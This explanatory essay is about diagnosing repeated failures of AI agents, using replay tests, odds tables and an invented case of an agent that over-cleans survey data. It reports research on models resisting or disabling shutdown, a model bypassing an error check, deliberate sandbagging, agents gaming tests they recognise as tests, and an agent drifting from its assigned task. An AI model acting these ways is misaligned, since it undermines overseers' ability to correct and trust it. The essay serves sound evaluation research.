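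Two models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret goal about astronomy software. The wording of the fault report is a more likely cause, although both models may also tend towards cautious changes. An investigator could test this by explicitly telling the agent to remove the conversion. If the agent then removed it in every run, the misreading would explain the failure. Asking the models to state their interpretation before editing made little difference. Across the 50 tasks, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%.

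GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks none of its five fixes worked. These tasks account for 68% of its failed runs. If each task is scored as a single check, at most about a quarter of GPT-5's error came from variation between runs. But an agent that solves a task 10% of the time will still fail all five runs 59% of the time, so GPT-5 may be able to solve some of those 19 tasks occasionally.

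Mehta overstates how similar the failed fixes were by calling them nearly identical. The average overlap between a model's failed fixes for the same task was between 0.18 and 0.39, where 1 means identical text. Fixes for unrelated tasks overlapped by only 0.01, but some of that gap is expected because any two fixes for one fault tend to change the same code. The agents seem to have interpreted the task the same way each time but written different code.

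Mechanical faults can be even more consistent. On a task from a plotting library, Gemini 3.1 Pro got stuck in all five runs, cycling through the same file-reading commands until it reached its 250-step limit without editing anything. Restarting the agent with more randomness may free it from a loop like this, but repeating the run did not.

Graders can also cause consistent failures. In Mehta's question-answering tests, about 30% of the repeated answers marked wrong on hard questions were correct but in a slightly different form. For example, the grader rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". An agent that gave this answer on every run would fail every time, despite being correct.

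Testing an agent on other tasks can help to separate a misreading from a more general problem, because a confusing fault report should mislead the agent only on that fault, while a wrong goal should also affect its other work. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can be consistent within one task and still behave very differently across tasks. Mehta gave the four models reports of ten faults that had already been repaired, and every model still edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. A learned preference for submitting changes could explain this, but so could trust in the user's report that the software was broken.

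### Different routes to the same end

Varied actions are weak evidence against a steady goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more of the 50 software tasks than any other model, yet its fixes for the same task varied the most. It had several ways to reach the right result, and an agent with a wrong goal could also have several ways to pursue it.

Across repeated runs, agents often vary details that don't matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs. Agents that kept to the same sequence succeeded more often, while variation in the inputs had no significant link with success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that, on other tasks, agents repeated the same kinds of action but changed the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones,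 perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a job. More variety of this kind is no reason to think that a model's goal has weakened.

To diagnose repeated failures, it is most useful to compare the state each run ended in, or was heading towards when it stopped. Scores are a poor substitute because runs with the same score could have failed in different ways. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expense reimbursement task, but that doesn't show whether it failed in the same way each time. A single weakness can also lead to very different scores, because early steps affect everything after them. *SaaS-Bench* gives this explanation for differences between runs, such as when another model earned 19 of 28 points in one run of a task and none in another.

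The end states of the two agents that wrote ten tests suggest that Agent B has a steady wrong goal, while their error-incoherence scores suggest that Agent A does. Agent A scores 0 and always leaves out the same ten functions, but if those are the ones that call outside services, it probably doesn't know how to test them. Agent B has a higher score and looks more erratic, but it writes exactly ten tests every time.

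That regularity is very unlikely to be an accident. If B decided whether to test each function by tossing a coin, it would write exactly ten tests in about 18% of runs, and in five runs in a row less than once in 5,000 attempts. B may be stopping at ten to keep its runs short, or it may have misread "twenty" as "ten". Both explanations predict ten tests in the next run as well, so the engineer has to change something to tell them apart, such as asking for thirty tests.

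## Diagnosing one failed run step by step

A research agent receives the results of a workplace survey and a request: "Clean the survey data and test whether employees who cycle to work take fewer sick days." The test needs only two columns, one for how each person commutes and one for sick days. The agent spends 300 steps correcting the spelling of town names, tidying job titles and writing a guide to all 60 columns. It then submits the dataset without running the test and attaches a note that the data is ready for analysis.

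This case is invented, and so are the probabilities below. They illustrate how an investigator could combine the tests from earlier sections.

The investigator starts with odds of 1:1:1 on three explanations, always listed in this order: weak competence, a weak or unstable goal, and a misdirected goal. A misdirected goal could explain almost any result unless the investigator specifies the goal. Here, the suspected goal is that the agent wants a perfectly clean dataset for its own sake.

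### Checking the harness and the request

The log shows that the agent stopped on its own with most of its budget left. Its statistics software was working, and it could still read the request at the end. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) make a similar check before diagnosing a failure. They exclude runs that ended in a technical error or at the step limit, and keep a failure only if the agent also fails at least two of three fresh attempts.

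If the harness had replaced part of the history with a summary, the investigator could test whether that affected the model's actions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to test this by keeping the run fixed up to one decision, editing only the text the model sees there, and comparing the actions it chooses with and without the edit.

The request is more likely than the harness to have caused the failure, because "clean the survey data" could be read as a separate task. The investigator starts several new runs with a clearer request: "Report whether employees who cycle to work take fewer sick days. Clean only what this test needs."

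Clearer instructions have stopped behaviour that looked much more alarming, in which models seemed to want to survive. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind studied models that sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The models had also been told to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating worrying behaviour, the resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority.

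That is strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive, which should have persisted when the wording changed. It is weaker evidence against a mild drive, because an agent might prefer to keep running and still obey a clear order. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared.

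Prompt wording doesn't explain every case, however. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw scheming almost vanish when prompts didn't stress the goal's importance. It also reports that researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language, and one of their models still disabled another's shutdown mechanism.

In the survey case, the agent keeps polishing the dataset in most of the fresh runs. Suppose this would happen 80% of the time under each of the three explanations, but only 10% of the time if the original wording had caused the failure. The result then favors each of the three explanations over the wording by 8 to 1, but leaves the odds between the three at 1:1:1.

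### Testing the skill alone

Next, the investigator gives a fresh copy of the agent the raw survey and asks only for the comparison of sick days. The agent finds the two columns, removes the unusable rows and runs a suitable test. This step compares part of a task with the whole, as Everitt and colleagues' formula does.

If the agent had failed the small task, the investigator would have needed to know that the task was possible. *ProbeAgent* (2026) therefore gives every follow-up task a reference solution and validates the task before trying it on the agent.

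If the agent succeeds at a short request for one comparison, weak competence is a less likely explanation for the failed run, but it's still possible. The agent may believe that a test is invalid until every column is clean, and the short request might never lead it to act on that belief.

### Reminding the agent of its task

The investigator restores the original run to step 150 and reminds the agent that it has to report whether cyclists take fewer sick days. The agent agrees, then goes back to the job titles "so that the result will be reliable".

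A reminder should usually revive a goal that has lapsed, so this result counts against an unstable goal. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because an agent would carry on cleaning whether it thought the test needed perfect data or wanted perfect data for its own sake.

### Rerunning from before the first mistake

To rerun the agent from before its first mistake, the investigator has to find that mistake. Bi and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that checks a run against explicit rules of behaviour, such as requiring each action to fit the reasoning just before it. A language model judges each rule using only the relevant steps. The method keeps every suspected fault and its evidence until the end, then selects one.

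On runs with injected faults, the method identified the exact step 28% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 18% for simpler ways of asking a model. It still gets the step wrong in most runs, and it looks for the most damaging fault, which may not be the first. The investigator should therefore treat its answer as one candidate among several.

A broken rule may not have caused the failure either. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applied twenty rules from a telecoms support policy to 456 runs, and the agents broke a formatting rule in 452 of them. A rule that agents break in nearly every run can't explain why some runs fail and others don't.

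In the survey case, a useful rule is that every cleaning step must improve data the test needs. The agent first breaks this rule at step 41, when it starts cleaning the town names. The investigator restores the run to step 40, makes the agent check the two relevant columns instead, and lets it continue.

The investigator also needs copies that repeat the original action, because an agent may do better on a second try by chance. Canale and Soulis run five copies of each kind and subtract the success rate of the unchanged copies from that of the changed ones. If four of the five changed copies succeed and one of the five unchanged copies does, they credit the change with raising the success rate by 60 percentage points.

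Restarting the whole task is a poor substitute for changing a suspicious step. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents. A fresh run reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, but when it didn't, the agents usually failed in a different way. Starting again repaired at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts, while a single change at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%.

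Even a restored copy may not match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states whose contents seemed identical to the originals. The five copies of each state always behaved alike, so comparing them only with one another would not have revealed any mismatch with the original run. But when the tools failed at random 20% of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the researchers had saved the files but not the position of the random number generator.

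The investigator can also blame the wrong step. If the agent decides again at step 5, it also remakes every later decision, so step 5 can appear to matter when it doesn't. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) suggests looking for the latest step where a new decision still rescues the run, but has tested this rule only on small artificial examples with known causes.

A diagnosis may still be correct when the change based on it fails to fix the run. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a result inconclusive if the agent didn't carry out the change, which happened in 57 of 99 attempts on one set of tasks. In one attempt, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. Other failures need more than one change. *VERSE* (2026) turned 50.3% of 298 failures into successes with one change and 67.1% with up to five.

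In the survey case, the agent does check the two columns, so the result is informative. In nearly all the copies, both changed and unchanged, it then goes back to polishing, often starting with a different column. If the work on town names had caused its goal to lapse, removing that step should have helped. Removing it made little difference, which is further evidence against an unstable goal.

### Making the dataset useless

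The final test is a form of outcome devaluation. At step 150 of the original run, the investigator tells one copy of the agent that the analysis must use the raw file and that the user will delete the cleaned one. A second copy gets a similar message about an unrelated file. The first copy abandons the cleaned file and runs its test on the raw one, while the second keeps polishing the cleaned file.

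This suggests that the agent was cleaning the data for the sake of the test, not because it wanted a perfectly clean dataset. The table gives the assumed probability of each result under each explanation.

| Test | Result | Weak competence | Weak or unstable goal | Misdirected goal | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the harness and clarify the request | Harness works, polishing continues | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1:1:1 |
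| Ask for the statistical test alone | Agent runs it correctly | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1:4:4 |
| Remind the agent of its task | Agent goes back to polishing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1:2:4 |
| Rerun from step 40 with one change | Agent goes back to polishing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1:1:4 |
| Make the dataset useless | Agent stops polishing and runs the test | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9:5:4 |

Each row multiplies the odds above it by the three probabilities. The last row, for example, turns 1:1:4 into 0.9:0.5:0.4, or 9:5:4. The final probabilities are 50% for weak competence, 28% for a weak or unstable goal and 22% for a misdirected one.

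The agent can evidently run the test, so weak competence here would mean a false belief about what the test requires. But 50% is not enough to tell a false belief from a weak goal, so the investigator's next step is to find out which it is.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real investigation of this kind. The model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to add an automatic error check to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. If the amount of work was putting the model off, fewer errors should have led to fewer workarounds, and they did. When the researchers asked the model what should be done in such a situation, it never said to leave the errors alone. They concluded that the model was lazy rather than mistaken about what it should do.

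For the survey agent, the investigator could vary the mess in the two columns the test needs. An agent with a weak goal should run the test more often when those columns are nearly clean. For an agent that believes all 60 columns must be clean, mess in the other 58 should matter just as much. The investigator could also ask what another analyst ought to do with the survey. If the agent says the analyst must clean every column first, a false belief becomes a much more likely explanation.

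### Changing one result

Suppose the agent had kept polishing the dataset after learning that the user would delete it. The probabilities for the last row would then be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the odds would become 1:5:36. A misdirected goal would be by far the most likely explanation, at 86%, instead of the least likely, at 22%. Because this one result changes the conclusion so much, the investigator should repeat the last test with several copies and different messages before acting on it.

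The diagnosis depends as much on the assumed probabilities as on the test results, and measuring those probabilities would require agents with known faults. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests building pairs of agents that take the same bad action for different reasons. In one trial, an agent with a secret instruction sent money to an email address one letter away from the correct one. Another agent did the same by mistake, because the researchers had changed the address everywhere it appeared in the agent's history. Running a test on many such pairs would show how often each kind of agent passes it.

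Reading the model's internal activity is not yet a good replacement for these experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI investigators to predict whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those who saw only the transcript. The researchers found the right answers by making each change and sampling 30 responses.

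### Two tests with the same cause

Multiplying down the table is valid only if each row's probabilities take account of the results above it. The probabilities for the reminder and the rerun could easily fail this condition, because both copies of the agent share the first 40 steps.

Suppose the agent read a lab handbook at step 12 warning that messy data ruin good science. If the agent was persuaded by the handbook, it would both ignore the reminder and go back to polishing in the rerun; otherwise it would do neither. Once the reminder has failed, the result of the rerun is certain under all three explanations, so the odds should stay at 1:2:4 instead of moving to 1:1:4.

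The final odds would then be 9:10:4, making a weak goal more likely than weak competence, at 43% to 39%. Counting the handbook's influence twice would therefore change the most likely explanation.

The investigator can avoid this by removing the handbook from the history before the rerun. But that may appear to have no effect if something else in the history is enough to keep the agent polishing. Aditya and Gerson ran into this problem with the fundraising email about a surveillance company. Changing the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first. After they removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced the model's warnings from 18% of runs to 13%, a small drop that testing one factor at a time would have missed.

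*Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same kind of investigation, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action. This agreement is much weaker evidence if one weakness affects every experiment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticises developers' safety assessments for this reason. Models can probably recognise many of the tests and might underperform on purpose, so more tests of the same kind add little assurance.

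### An agent that recognises the test

The message about deleting the cleaned file is unusual halfway through a job. An agent that wants a perfectly clean dataset might guess that someone is watching how it responds, and run the statistical test for that reason.

If a third of agents with this misdirected goal would see through the message and behave well, the probability that such an agent stops polishing rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the final odds become 9:5:16. A misdirected goal is then the most likely explanation, at 53%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

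It is unclear how much a model's recognition that it is being tested matters in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding such remarks to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on models' answers.

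Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study of Gemini models that realised a test was meant to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took it.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish between noticing that a situation is artificial and working out what it is meant to measure. Only an agent that has worked out what is being measured knows how to game the result. In their fundraising experiment, runs in which the model mentioned a test had almost the same results as runs in which it didn't. The survey investigator could make the same comparison, but this would miss an agent that recognised the test without mentioning it. A better precaution is to put the news about the raw file somewhere the agent would expect it, such as an updated project plan.

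### An agent that fails on purpose

The skill test is valid only if the agent tries. If the agent had deliberately botched the comparison of sick days, which researchers call sandbagging, the odds after that test would have been 4:1:1 instead of 1:4:4, and the estimated probability of weak competence would have been 67% instead of 11%.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) detects deliberate failure with a method borrowed from neuropsychologists' tests for patients who may be faking an impairment. Suppose the investigator gives the agent 20 small datasets and asks whether each one supports a hypothesis, yes or no. An agent that guesses will get about 10 right, and will get 4 or fewer only 0.6% of the time. A score of 4 suggests that the agent knows the answers and is avoiding them, unless it is reading the results backwards by mistake.

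An agent can defeat this check by aiming for 10. Small models told to underperform in the study also didn't show the telltale pattern, because they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that in a real audit it would be hard to tell deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to bring out a model's ability.

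Underperforming on purpose doesn't prove that an agent has a hidden goal, either. In one environment, DeepSeek R1 read documents that described what would happen to a model that scored too well. R1 often took these as an instruction to score badly, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Aditya and Gerson thought OpenAI's o3 might have been similarly confused about what the user wanted, but later called the evidence for this "far from conclusive".

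The survey agent's other work may be the best check on a failed skill test. If the agent got the comparison wrong when the investigator asked for it, but ran the same kind of comparison correctly in an earlier job or after losing its cleaned dataset, a missing skill would no longer explain the failure.
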